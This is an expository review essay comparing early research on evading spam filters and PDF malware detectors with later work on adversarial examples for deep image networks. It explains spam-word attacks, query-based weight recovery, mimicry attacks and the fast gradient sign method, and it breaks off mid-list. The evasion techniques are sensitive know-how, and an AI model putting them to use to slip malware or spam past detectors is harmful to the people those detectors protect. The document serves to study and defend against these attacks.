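# What research on evading classical machine-learning models anticipated and missed about deep networks

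## Two bodies of research and how to compare them

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as email into spam and legitimate mail, after fitting its internal numbers to examples whose categories are already known. An attacker can often make a trained classifier err by changing the input, without altering the program. This is called an evasion attack. For example, a spammer might misspell a word, or a malware author might add harmless content to an infected file. Researchers in computer security have studied such attacks since 2004, at first mostly against fairly simple statistical models.

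Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that builds classifiers from many stacked layers of simple units. In December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that deep networks for image recognition mislabel pictures after changes too small for a person to notice. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. A far larger literature followed, and some security researchers now object to the habit of dating the whole field from that paper. The two groups were nominally working on nearly the same problem. We can only determine idea by idea how much of what the second group found was already known to the first, and whether any of that earlier work had reached the second group.

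### Four kinds of model

A hypothetical spam filter might measure only how often an email contains the words "cheap", "prize" and "meeting". It would represent each email as a list of three numbers, x = (x₁, x₂, x₃), called features. Most classifiers use a discriminant function, g(x), to turn the features into one continuous score, which they compare with a threshold. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; online copy of a 2013 paper) uses the convention that a score below zero means legitimate and any other score means malicious.

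A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b

Suppose training has produced the weights 2, 1 and −1, with b = −3. An email with three uses of "cheap", two of "prize" and none of "meeting" then scores 6 + 2 − 0 − 3 = 5, and the filter blocks it. The gradient lists how fast the score changes as each feature grows. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the list of weights, (2, 1, −1), and it is the same for every email. An attacker who knows the gradient can tell which word affects the score most and whether to add or remove it.

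The support vector machine, or SVM, is in its plain form also a linear classifier. Many boundaries may separate the spam from the legitimate mail in the training set, and the SVM picks the one that leaves the widest gap to the nearest training example, as Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, explain. The version with a kernel scores a new email by comparing it with the training emails z₁, z₂ and so on:

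g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ k(x, zᵢ) + b

Here yᵢ is the label of the training email (+1 or −1), and αᵢ is a weight learned in training, which is zero for emails that lie well clear of the boundary. The kernel k measures the similarity of two emails. A popular kernel, the radial basis function (RBF), equals 1 when two emails have identical features and falls towards 0 as their features grow further apart. The boundary can now curve around clusters of examples. The gradient now varies from point to point, but anyone who can differentiate the kernel can compute it at any point. The 2013 evasion paper gives the formulas for the RBF and polynomial kernels.

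Tree ensembles work quite differently. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, each about one feature ("does 'cheap' occur fewer than 1.5 times?"), and ends at a leaf that holds a number. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, define the ensemble's score as the sum of the leaf values from all its trees:

g(x) = T₁(x) + T₂(x) + … + Tₘ(x)

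If a tree contains only the question above, going from three uses of "cheap" to two doesn't change its output, but going from two to one makes the output jump. The score changes in steps, with a slope of zero on each step and an undefined slope at each edge, so the attacker can't follow a gradient to a good edit and has to search for one by some other means.

A deep network passes the features through a chain of layers, each of which takes weighted sums of its inputs and then bends them with a simple nonlinear function. With three layers,

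g(x) = φ₃(φ₂(φ₁(x)))

The formula may contain millions of weights, but the chain rule still yields its gradient one layer at a time. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that backpropagation, which training already uses, computes the gradient with respect to the input efficiently.

The classical models are linear classifiers, SVMs and other kernel methods, decision trees and tree ensembles. The line between these and deep networks is slightly blurred, because Biggio and colleagues also attacked a neural network in 2013. That network is related to deep networks but is hardly one itself, since it has a single hidden layer between input and output.

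### What the attacker may change

An attacker with unlimited freedom could evade any filter by replacing the spam with a birthday greeting, but the email would no longer advertise anything. Evasion is therefore an interesting problem only when the change is limited. This limit is called the perturbation budget, and setting it requires a way to measure the size of a change. Three measures, called norms, are most common. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all features, the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single feature. For the email that scored 5, some possible edits compare as follows.

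| Edit | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | New score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete "cheap" three times | 3 | 3 | 3 | −1 | legitimate |
| One fewer "cheap", one fewer "prize", one more "meeting" | 3 | 1.73 | 1 | 1 | spam |
| Two fewer "cheap", two fewer "prize", two more "meeting" | 6 | 3.46 | 2 | −3 | legitimate |
| Add "meeting" six times | 6 | 6 | 6 | −1 | legitimate |

The choice of norm decides which attack is best. With an ℓ1 budget of 3, the attacker should use it all on "cheap", the word with the largest weight. With an ℓ∞ budget of 2, that edit is too large, but he can change all three words at once and reach a lower score than with the ℓ1 budget. According to Kantchelian and colleagues, ℓ1 generally favours changes concentrated in a few features, ℓ∞ favours small changes spread evenly over all of them, and ℓ2 lies between. *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field by Biggio and Roli (2017),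 describes ℓ1 attacks on images as scattered specks of noise, and ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks as a faint blur. Not every norm suits every kind of data. If the filter recorded only whether a word occurs, every possible edit to a feature would have size 1, so an ℓ∞ budget would either forbid all changes or allow all of them.

Security researchers often needed limits on an attacker's changes that no plain norm expresses. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek gave each feature its own weight per unit of change, which amounts to a weighted ℓ1 norm. Other attackers can add content but not remove it, and only the last row of the table applies to a spammer in that position.

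There are also two ways of turning a budget into an attack. Biggio and colleagues fix the budget and look for the lowest score within it:

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ dₘₐₓ

where x⁰ is the original input and d the chosen distance. This is a maximum-confidence attack. A minimum-distance attack instead looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The reason they give for preferring the first is practical: an input that only just crosses the boundary is easy to stop by shifting the threshold. If the owner of the spam filter started to block everything that scores −2 or more, the emails at −1 in the table would fail and the one at −3 would still get through.

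### What the attacker knows

With perfect knowledge, also known as the white-box setting, the attacker knows the trained model's features, its type of classifier and, in the example, the numbers 2, 1, −1 and −3. Earlier work on spam made this assumption, which Lowd and Meek called unrealistic. It is still useful as a worst case, because a model that withstands an attacker with full information should withstand one with less.

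In the limited-knowledge setting of Biggio and colleagues, the attacker knows which features the filter uses and what type of model it is, for example that it is linear, but has neither the weights nor the training data. He collects his own emails, submits them to the filter for labels if he can, and trains a surrogate, a model that stands in for the one he cannot inspect. Suppose his surrogate has the weights 1.7, 1.2 and −0.8. All three differ from the real filter's weights, but "cheap" is still the word that counts most toward a spam label, and deleting it three times also gets the email past the real filter. Researchers call it transfer when an input crafted against one model also works against another.

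Biggio and Roli later named this middle setting grey-box and added a black-box one, where the attacker can do little more than send queries and read the answers. They are sceptical of papers that claim attacks with no knowledge. Their scepticism seems justified, because anyone attacking an image classifier knows that its features are pixels, and anyone attacking a network that tells animals apart knows that its training set contained pictures of animals. The content of the answers also matters. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a paper on Windows malware, separates attackers who can compute gradients from those who see only a score and those who see only a verdict of malicious or benign. Many deployed products return just the verdict. A threat model combines such assumptions about knowledge with the attacker's goal and permitted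 changes. Results obtained under different threat models are hard to compare even when the attacks look alike.

### Two communities

The security researchers started by questioning a statistical assumption. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues wrote that nearly all data-mining algorithms assume the process producing the data does not respond to the algorithm, whereas in spam, intrusion and fraud detection an adversary actively alters the data to avoid being caught. Later researchers worked mainly on spam filters, malware detectors and systems that monitor network traffic for break-ins. In all of these, the attacker has something to gain, and the defender expects the attacker to respond. Once a filter has learned to block "cheap", the spammer writes "che4p". The filter's owner then retrains it on the new messages, and the spammer changes tactics again. In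 2006 spammers started putting their text inside attached images, and when filters learned to read the images, spammers added noise to make the text illegible to software. An edited spam message still has to sell and an edited virus still has to run, but neither has to look unchanged. The researchers had their own venues, including a 2007 workshop at the machine-learning conference NIPS and AISec, an annual workshop on artificial intelligence and security that held its tenth edition in 2017.

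Deep-learning researchers began by studying their models, without attackers in mind. Szegedy and colleagues wanted to understand what image networks had learned, and later researchers largely treated adversarial examples as evidence about the models. Goodfellow and colleagues, for instance, took them as a sign that networks with excellent test scores had failed to learn the concepts behind the labels, and as an opportunity to train better ones. Researchers in this field used standard collections of handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour pictures (CIFAR-10) and photographs (ImageNet). They counted any wrong label as a failure, whereas a spammer cares about only one kind of error, and they required the altered picture to still show the same thing to a human viewer. The field grew quickly, and Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers posted online in the two years before their survey.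 The two communities overlapped somewhat, since the 2013 evasion paper includes a demonstration on MNIST digits, but they had different motives and audiences.

### Four possible findings

An idea in the newer work can relate to the older work in four ways. It was *carried over* if later researchers took it from earlier work, and *rediscovered* if they found it again independently. It was *contradicted* if earlier researchers believed the opposite, as when security researchers expected nonlinear classifiers to resist evasion better than linear ones. It was *absent* if earlier work did not address it. Absence is the hardest to establish, because a single forgotten workshop paper could disprove it. An idea can also be both carried over and rediscovered, if one group cites its source and another finds the idea independently.

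Influence is easiest to show when the later authors acknowledge it. Biggio and colleagues write that their gradient attack was inspired by a technique Golland published in 2002 for kernel classifiers, which is nearly conclusive evidence. Without such a statement, inferring influence from similar formulas can lead to serious errors. For example, Kantchelian and colleagues look for the nearest input with a different label, a minimum-distance problem. Biggio and Roli write the problem of Szegedy and colleagues in the same form, so a reader with only the equations would trace the definition to the deep-learning paper. But Kantchelian and colleagues say that they follow the 2013 security paper, whose formula swaps the objective and the constraint.

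Similar methods can also have a common cause. Both communities used models with computable gradients, and the gradient is the obvious tool for finding which small change to an input will affect the output most. Biggio and Roli recall that the answer was "readily available" when they wondered how to attack a nonlinear classifier, and it was at least as available to people who trained networks by backpropagation every day.

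Neither Szegedy and colleagues, with thirteen references, nor Goodfellow and colleagues, with nineteen, cite any of the earlier work on evading spam filters or malware detectors. This is consistent with independent discovery, although people do not cite everything they have read or heard. Biggio and Roli's account is probably better evidence. They wrote part of the older literature and would have gained more credit by claiming that it influenced the work on deep networks, yet they describe the gradient attacks of 2013 as parallel discoveries that started from different premises.

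## Spam filters and the linear explanation of adversarial examples

In a 2025 lecture that updates the survey by Biggio and Roli, Biggio evades a linear spam filter by hand. The filter lets through only messages that score below zero. His message, a stock tip, scores +6 because "start" has a weight of +2 and "bang", "portfolio", "winner" and "year" have weights of +1 each. He changes "start" and "bang" to "St4rt" and "b4ng", which have no weights, and the score falls to +3. He then adds "campus", which has a weight of −4, and the message passes at −1.

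The spammer can evade the filter with two edits instead of three. The filter also has a weight of −3 for "university", so adding "university" and "campus" to the original text gives 6 − 3 − 4 = −1, with no misspellings. Whether he should prefer this depends on how much each edit harms his message. Misspellings look shoddy, but a stock tip that mentions a university campus may puzzle its readers.

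### The cheapest disguise

Dalvi and colleagues built their 2004 paper around these costs. They treated spam filtering as a game between a spammer and the owner of a naive Bayes filter, the standard type at the time. Such a filter compares how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, takes the logarithm of the ratio, and adds up the results. It is therefore a linear classifier whose weights are log ratios. The spammer pays a cost Wᵢ for changing feature i, and he receives a fixed gain when a message that the filter would have blocked gets through. His best plan is to solve

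minimise Σ Wᵢ subject to Σ Δᵢ ≥ gap(x)

Both sums run over the features the spammer changes. Δᵢ is how much changing feature i lowers the score, and gap(x) is how far the original score lies above the threshold. If the lowest total cost exceeds the gain, he sends the message unchanged. Finding the exact solution is as hard as the knapsack problem of choosing the best set of items that fits in a bag. But if he rounds the scores, he can quickly build up an answer one feature at a time.

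The owner of the filter moves second, and he knows the spammer's costs. When a message x′ arrives, he works out which spam messages the spammer would have turned into x′ and adds up their probabilities:

Pₐ(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over every x that the spammer would turn into x′

He then uses this sum in place of the ordinary estimate. A stock tip containing "university" and "campus" becomes suspicious, because a spammer would add those words to disguise an ordinary stock tip. Conversely, a message that looks like spam but would have been easy to disguise is probably not spam, since a spammer would have disguised it.

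Dalvi and colleagues tested both moves on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages sent to a linguistics mailing list. The spammer gained 20 points for each message that got through. In the simplest version he lost 1 point per added word, so he could add up to twenty words without a net loss. The figures below are for a filter owner who considers blocking a legitimate message ten times as bad as letting spam through.

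| What the spammer may do | Spam missed by the plain filter (of 481) | Spam missed by the filter that expects him |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | – |
| Add words at a fixed price each | 481 | 93 |
| Add words and pay by length | 477 | 94 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

When the spammer adds words, the second filter undoes all of the attack's gains, and it also stops blocking the two legitimate messages that the plain filter had blocked. The result is remarkable, but it generously assumes that the owner knows what the spammer's edits cost and that the spammer doesn't know the owner has adapted. Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for more rounds, with the spammer learning a new model of the filter in each, and the two sides never settled. Words that helped the spammer in one round appeared in so much spam that they stopped helping, so the spammer dropped them, and after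 another round they were useful again.

### Finding the weights by sending test messages

Spammers do not usually know a filter's weights. The attacker in Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* starts with one message that the filter blocks, one that it lets through, and the ideal version of his sales pitch, xᵃ. He can send test messages to an account behind the filter and see whether they arrive. His cost function is

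a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

where aᵢ is the price of changing feature i by one unit. Removing the name of the product, for instance, would cost more than removing most other words. He wants a message that passes at close to the lowest possible cost, and he wants to find it with a number of queries that doesn't explode as the number of features grows.

When the features are continuous, Lowd and Meek proved that he can always do this. He changes the blocked message into the passing one, one feature at a time, until the verdict flips. The last feature he changed must have a non-zero weight. By repeatedly halving that last change, he finds a message almost exactly on the boundary. He then moves the same feature one full unit further to the passing side, which puts the score below the threshold by almost exactly that feature's weight. From there he changes each of the other features in turn until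 the verdict flips, and the size of the change needed gives that feature's weight relative to the first. Once he has the weights, his best attack is to put the entire change into the feature with the highest |wᵢ|/aᵢ, the ratio of weight to penalty per unit of change, because any other feature would incur a larger penalty for the same drop in score.

Words that are either present or absent make the problem harder, because the attacker can change each of them only once. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. But the attacker can proceed without knowing which words can affect the verdict. He starts with any message that passes the filter and undoes edits one by one as long as it still passes. Then he tries to replace two edits with a single different one.

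In Biggio's message, the attacker cannot undo any of the three edits, because the score would be 0 without "b4ng", 1 without "St4rt", and 3 without "campus". But he can replace the two misspellings with "university", which leaves the two-word solution. If all edits count equally, then once no such swap works, his message has at most twice the minimum number of edits.

In practice the procedure did better than this guarantee. Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy (maxent), on 500,000 Hotmail messages that their recipients had labelled. Maxent fits its weights directly to separate spam from legitimate mail. The attacker could choose from a dictionary of 23,000 words, and the median solution took 23 edits against naive Bayes and 10 against maxent. The median solution used 14% more edits than the optimum for naive Bayes and 17% more for maxent, and no solution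 used more than 50% more. These figures exclude the 16% of naive Bayes runs and 28% of maxent runs in which the attacker never found a first word that changed the filter's classification.

The number of queries was a more serious obstacle. Disguising one piece of spam took a median of 261,000 test messages against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maxent. Limiting the attacker to 1,000 common words cut the queries to about 25,000 and 10,000, but the disguises then needed 34 and 12 edits.

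### Good words

A list of words that disguises many messages would spread this effort over a whole mailing. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, also from 2005, Lowd and Meek looked for such lists. They rescaled the weights of both filters so that adding words with a total weight of −1 would let through half of the spam that each filter had blocked.

A spammer who cannot query the filter has to guess which words to add. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because so many spammers had already tried them. The most common English words helped, but the spammer usually needed more than a thousand. Words that are frequent in ordinary text but rare in spam worked best. A spammer who can query the filter starts from a message that it only just blocks, adds dictionary words one at a time, and keeps the words that get the message through. With many more queries,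 the spammer can also rank these words and use only the strongest.

| Attack | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maxent |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess, no queries | 112 | 149 |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083 queries) | 20 (4,262 queries) |
| Strongest good words | 29 (61,982 queries) | 9 (68,987 queries) |

The guesses in the first row look a little more effective than they would be in practice, because the spammer would have to know which collection of texts to take the words from. The 112 words against naive Bayes came from Reuters news articles, but the spammer would need 735 words from the same source against maxent.

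The maxent filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes before any attack, but it was much easier to evade with queries. Lowd and Meek attributed this to its few very large weights. Its most negative weight was −0.63, against −0.13 for naive Bayes, so a couple of words with such weights could provide most of the score change needed to evade the filter. When they retrained the maxent filter with a stronger preference for small weights, each attack needed 60% to 100% more words, though the filter was still easier to evade than naive Bayes.

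The only defence Lowd and Meek found effective was frequent retraining. Attacks that used queries had reduced the amount of blocked spam by between 63% and almost 100%. After Lowd and Meek added disguised messages to the training data, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack. This defence depends on the filter's owner retraining faster than the spammer can find new words, and the two researchers admitted that this was partly a hope.

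### From a few words to every pixel

Goodfellow and colleagues started from the same kind of sum nine years later, but with pixels in place of words. Digital images often store each pixel value with 8 bits, so they discard any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range from black to white. A sensible classifier shouldn't react to changes of that size. Suppose that an attacker may change every input by up to ε. If η is the list of changes, a linear score moves from w·x to w·x + w·η. To push it up as far as possible, he raises every input that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every input that has a negative weight by ε:

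η = ε sign(w), which moves the score by ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

If the weights have an average size of m, the shift is εmn, so it grows with the number of inputs n even though no single input changes by more than ε. With m = 0.01 and ε = 1/255, the score for a handwritten digit of 28 × 28 pixels (784 inputs) moves by 784 × 0.01/255, or about 0.03. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels (150,528 inputs), it moves by about 5.9.

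The changes have to push the classifier's output in the same direction. If the attacker raised and lowered the photograph's inputs at random, most of the effects would cancel out, and with weights of equal size the typical shift would be εm√n, or about 0.015. This is why a classifier can tolerate ordinary noise and still fail when someone chooses the sign of each change.

So far this concerns only linear models. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly too. Their designers want them to, since such networks are easier to train. The popular rectified linear unit, for example, passes on positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If a network is nearly linear around an image, its gradient can play the part of the weights, which leads to the fast gradient sign method:

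η = ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, θ is the network's weights, and y is the correct label. The attacker computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel, keeps only the signs, and changes every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. This takes one pass of backpropagation, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had to run a slow optimisation for each image. For logistic regression, a linear classifier, the method is exact.

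| Model | Images | ε | Error rate under attack | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s against 7s | 0.25 | 99% | – |
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The softmax classifier extends logistic regression to all ten digits, and maxout networks are deep networks built from units that output the largest of several linear functions. Logistic regression misread only 1.6% of the unaltered 3s and 7s. Most of the impressive error rates came from visible changes. On MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.25 is a quarter of the full range. Goodfellow and colleagues justified changes of this size on the grounds that people can still read the digits, but people can also see that something is wrong. For changes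 too small to notice, the paper gives a demonstration on GoogLeNet, a large network for photographs, with an ε of 0.007.

The success of a single step is limited evidence for the linear explanation, because a strongly curved function can also rise along its gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues obtained more direct evidence by moving a digit further and further along the attack direction and tracking a maxout network's scores. The scores changed in nearly straight segments, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range. This counts against the suggestion of Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples sit in tiny scattered pockets, although the published plot shows only one digit. Goodfellow and colleagues also attacked a shallow network built from radial basis functions, which is far from linear. It still misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in these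 mistakes was only 1.2%.

### Does the number of pixels matter?

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the linear explanation leaves out the original score, w·x, which is also a sum over all the inputs. A shift of 5.9 is large relative to a score of 6 but trivial relative to 600. If weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, w·x grows in proportion to n, just as w·η does. The photograph has 192 times as many inputs as the digit, so its score moves 192 times as far, but the score itself may also be 192 times as large.

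To test this, Tanay and Griffin enlarged the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which gave the classifier 51 times as many inputs. They added a little noise to both versions and trained a linear SVM on each. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of the digits took changes with an ℓ2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread over all the pixels, this is a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the extra inputs had not made the classifier easier to fool.

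This seems to refute the simple claim that more inputs mean more vulnerability, at least for enlarged copies of the same picture. It doesn't settle the question for neural networks, because the distribution of their weights changes as the input grows. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) point out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that engineers usually start training from random weights with a variance of 1/n, where n is the number of inputs, to keep the signals inside the network about the same size as n grows. A typical weight then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the worst-case shift grows as n × 1/√n = √n, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted that it would grow as n.

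For weights of exactly this size and an ε of 1/255, the shift is about 0.11 for the digit and 1.5 for the photograph, which is 14 times as much rather than 192 times. The original score stays about the same size, so the attacker still gains from the extra inputs. Dimension therefore matters, though less than the 2014 paper claimed.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the √n growth for almost all current types of feedforward network, but only before training. In their experiments, the growth persisted after training and faded as they increased regularisation, a penalty that in this case keeps the gradients small. This may reconcile the two results, since the SVMs in the enlargement test were also fairly heavily regularised. Tanay and Griffin note that less regularisation would have lowered the SVMs' error rate.

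### Boundaries that lean towards the data

Tanay and Griffin's second objection was that linear behaviour isn't sufficient to produce adversarial examples. They made images of 100 × 100 pixels in which the left half was random noise and the right half was entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. A linear SVM learned to ignore the left half. Changing its classification required turning the right half past mid-grey, at which point a person would classify the image differently too. They concede that the example is artificial, but the classifier is linear and has 10,000 inputs, and the linear explanation doesn't account for why it should be safe from adversarial examples when a digit classifier is not.

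Tanay and Griffin's own explanation, which they call boundary tilting, starts from the fact that real images vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. Suppose there are two inputs. The first is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the second is always within 0.001 of zero. The classifiers g(x) = x₁ and g(x) = x₁ + 100x₂ label all of this data identically. An attacker has to move x₁ by more than 1 to fool the first classifier, but can fool the second by lowering x₂ by 0.02, which takes the score from 1 to −1. The second classifier's boundary is tilted so far that it passes very close to the data, and ordinary test images won't reveal this because none of them differ much in x₂. In one of Tanay and Griffin's calculations, the data varies a million times less in one direction than in the other, and tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes the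 labels of only 0.2% of the data.

They found that a linear SVM tilts in this way when it has too little regularisation. The angle between the SVM's weights and the line joining the average 3 to the average 7 was about 5% of a right angle with strong regularisation and 92% with weak regularisation. The weakly regularised SVM had overfitted its training digits, and faint, noise-like changes similar to those that fool GoogLeNet could fool it. So linear models can suffer from nearly invisible attacks, as Goodfellow and colleagues held, but the cause in this experiment was overfitting in directions where the data hardly varies.

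Tanay and Griffin suspected that deep networks fail for the same reason, but they ran no experiments on deep networks. The follow-up *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that training a network on adversarial examples removes the tilt, which would explain why attacks on networks trained this way produce images that look more like real data. Before Tanay and Griffin's paper, Goodfellow and colleagues had argued against overfitting as the explanation, asking why networks that overfit different training sets should make the same mistakes on the same altered images, as they often do. One possible answer is that the directions with little variation are a property of the data, so separately trained networks might tilt along the same ones, but this would need testing.

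Later evidence favours Goodfellow and colleagues' view that deep networks are locally linear. If the loss were exactly linear near an image, an attack of size ε would raise it by ε times the size of the gradient, measured in the norm that matches the attack. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that this prediction closely matched the damage attacks did. Networks with larger average gradients were more vulnerable, and penalising large gradients also gave some protection against attacks that take many small steps and don't depend on a straight path. Their method assumes that the network has usable gradients, so it applies less clearly to defences that hide them.

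Local linearity is a weaker claim than the original one, since a network can be nearly linear around each image and still have quite different gradients at different images. It also doesn't explain why the gradients are so large. In the two-input example, the weight of 100 gives the classifier both a large gradient and a tilted boundary. The linear explanation correctly describes how the damage adds up, but it doesn't explain why a classifier would acquire such a weight, whereas boundary tilting at least offers a reason.

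### How close the spam research came

The additive part of the linear explanation was already in the spam papers. In Dalvi and colleagues' paper, an evasion works when Σ Δᵢ ≥ gap(x), meaning that enough weighted changes have added up, however small each one is. The 112 good words that defeated naive Bayes each contributed less than 0.01 to a required total of 1. Goodfellow and colleagues cite none of this work, so it is reasonable to call their version a rediscovery.

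The fast gradient sign method for a linear model is also easy to derive from Lowd and Meek's result for continuous features. Both attacks move w·x as far as possible, Lowd and Meek's under an ℓ1 limit on the change and the fast gradient sign method under an ℓ∞ limit. The spam researchers had no reason to derive it, because a word is either in a message or not and can't be changed by a small amount such as 1/255, and a spammer doesn't need the edits to be invisible.

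In their data, the Hotmail filters had almost 290,000 features, with rescaled weights averaging at least 0.0199 in absolute value. If a spammer could have shifted every feature in the direction that helped evasion, less than a five-thousandth of a word per feature would have got the median blocked message through. Maxent was easier to evade with a few words because it had a few very large weights, but naive Bayes had larger weights on average, so it would have been easier to evade with small changes to every feature.

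The spam work does not address the effect of dimension, apart from one faint hint. Lowd and Meek's attacker needed fewer edits when he could choose from 23,000 words than when he had 1,000. However, the longer list helped by giving him better words to pick, not by letting thousands of negligible changes add up. The spam work does not address deep models at all. Dalvi and colleagues hoped to extend their method to decision trees, nearest-neighbour classifiers and SVMs, and Lowd and Meek wanted to study other types of classifier, but none of their papers gave any reason to expect that a model with many nonlinear layers would fail in the same way as a weighted list of words.

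## PDF malware detectors and the belief that nonlinear models resist evasion

Unlike a linear spam filter, a nonlinear classifier has no fixed list of weights for an attacker to learn, so it was reasonable to hope it would be harder to evade. Šrndić and Laskov (2013) seemed to confirm this in *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*, where they disguised 5,000 malicious files in the most aggressive way they could think of. They reported that the disguise worked about half the time against a linear SVM but only 0.025% of the time against an SVM with an RBF kernel. They concluded that the RBF model's robustness "must be rooted in its nonlinear transformation".

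Šrndić and Laskov presented this result at NDSS, a security conference, in February 2013. Their own later work undermined it within about a year.

### Copying a harmless file

A PDF file is a tree of nested objects such as pages, fonts and scripts, and Šrndić and Laskov described each file by the paths through its tree. The path /OpenAction/JS, which leads to a script that runs when someone opens the file, is a sign of malware. Malicious files often lack the path /Pages/Count, which leads to the number of pages, because they are badly formed. The detector recorded whether each of 6,087 paths was present. With an RBF kernel, it missed 44 of 38,207 malicious files and raised 10 false alarms on about 90,000 harmless ones.

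The attacker in Šrndić and Laskov's study knew the trained model. He could add paths to a malicious file, but he couldn't remove any, since that might break the exploit. Against a decision tree, he worked backwards from the malicious verdict through the questions that had led to it until he found one where an extra path would lead to a harmless verdict, and he added that path. This worked on a real malicious file, and Šrndić and Laskov thought it so trivial that they advised against using decision trees for security. Against the linear SVM, he added the paths with the most negative weights.

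The file that evaded the linear SVM did not evade the RBF version, so Šrndić and Laskov tried a mimicry attack, in which a malicious file imitates a harmless one. They took the harmless file that the SVM classified most confidently and added all of its paths to each of the 5,000 malicious files. This raised the number of malicious files that the SVM missed from 28 to 30.

Two extra misses in 5,000 is 0.04%, not the printed 0.025%, though both figures are tiny. The result for the linear SVM is less clear, because the paper gives it once as a success rate of 50% and once as a fall in accuracy to about 50%. Half of the 10,000 test files were harmless and unaltered, so 50% accuracy over the whole set would mean that nearly every malicious file evaded detection.

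Šrndić and Laskov said they had no rigorous explanation for the difference. They suspected that the paths an attacker controls are only loosely related to the features an RBF SVM uses, which result from a transformation that is hard to invert. They also suggested that more interpretable models are less robust, because the decision tree was both the easiest model to understand and the easiest to evade.

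### Why copying was a poor test

Copying the paths that make one file look harmless into another file works well against a linear classifier, because adding them lowers the score by the same amount in any file that lacks them. In an RBF SVM, the effect of adding a path depends on the rest of the file, because the score depends on the file's distance from the training examples.

Consider a toy detector with two training files: a malicious one with paths A, B and C, and a harmless one with paths D and E. A linear classifier might give A, B and C a weight of +1 each and D and E a weight of −2 each. An RBF classifier might use

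g(x) = k(x, malicious file) − k(x, harmless file) − 0.1, with k = exp(−d²/2)

where d² is the number of paths in which two files differ. A score below zero again means harmless.

| Paths in the attacker's file | Linear score | RBF score |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 | 0.82 |
| A, B, C, plus D and E copied from the harmless file | −1 | 0.04 |
| A, B, C, D, E, plus an unrelated path F | −1 | −0.01 |

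Copying D and E gets the file past the linear classifier but not the RBF classifier, because the file still contains A, B and C and is still closer to the malicious example. Adding F as well gets it past the RBF classifier. F occurs in neither training file, so adding it moves the file further from both examples, into a region where this classifier has no data and labels everything harmless. The RBF classifier is easy to evade, but someone who tested it only by copying would have thought it robust.

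This shows that the failure of copying couldn't rule out the same weakness in the real detector, though it doesn't prove that the detector had it. Šrndić and Laskov allowed the attacker full knowledge of the RBF SVM, but the attacker used it only once, to choose which harmless file to copy. They noted that finding the best change to a file is a nonconvex optimisation problem for an RBF SVM, and they didn't try to solve it. *Digital Investigation of PDF Files*, a 2017 article on PDF malware, distinguishes mimicry, which uses no specific knowledge of the system under attack, from more sophisticated attacks, which use the classification function to get past the detector with as few changes as possible.

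An attacker can also avoid the difficulty by hiding malicious content inside a harmless file, so that most of the file's structure is harmless. Maiorca, Corona and Giacinto (2013), in *Looking at the bag is not enough to find the bomb*, called this reverse mimicry and found that it easily defeated detectors that rely on a file's structure.

Šrndić and Laskov's own field trial contained a warning. They retrained the RBF SVM every week for ten weeks, and in one week it missed 1,842 malicious files that all had the same 99 paths. These files made up 37% of that week's malware. The SVM caught another 2,595 files that had the same 99 paths plus 11 more. The files probably came from a single source that was generating variants automatically. A linear SVM also missed the smaller group, so nonlinearity offered no protection in this case.

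### Following the gradient

A better test would consult the classifier's score at every step. Biggio and colleagues presented such an attack in September 2013, and Šrndić and Laskov were two of the paper's eight authors. The attacker looks for the lowest score g(x) within a distance dₘₐₓ of the original file x⁰, and proceeds as follows:

1. Start at x⁰ and compute the gradient of g there.
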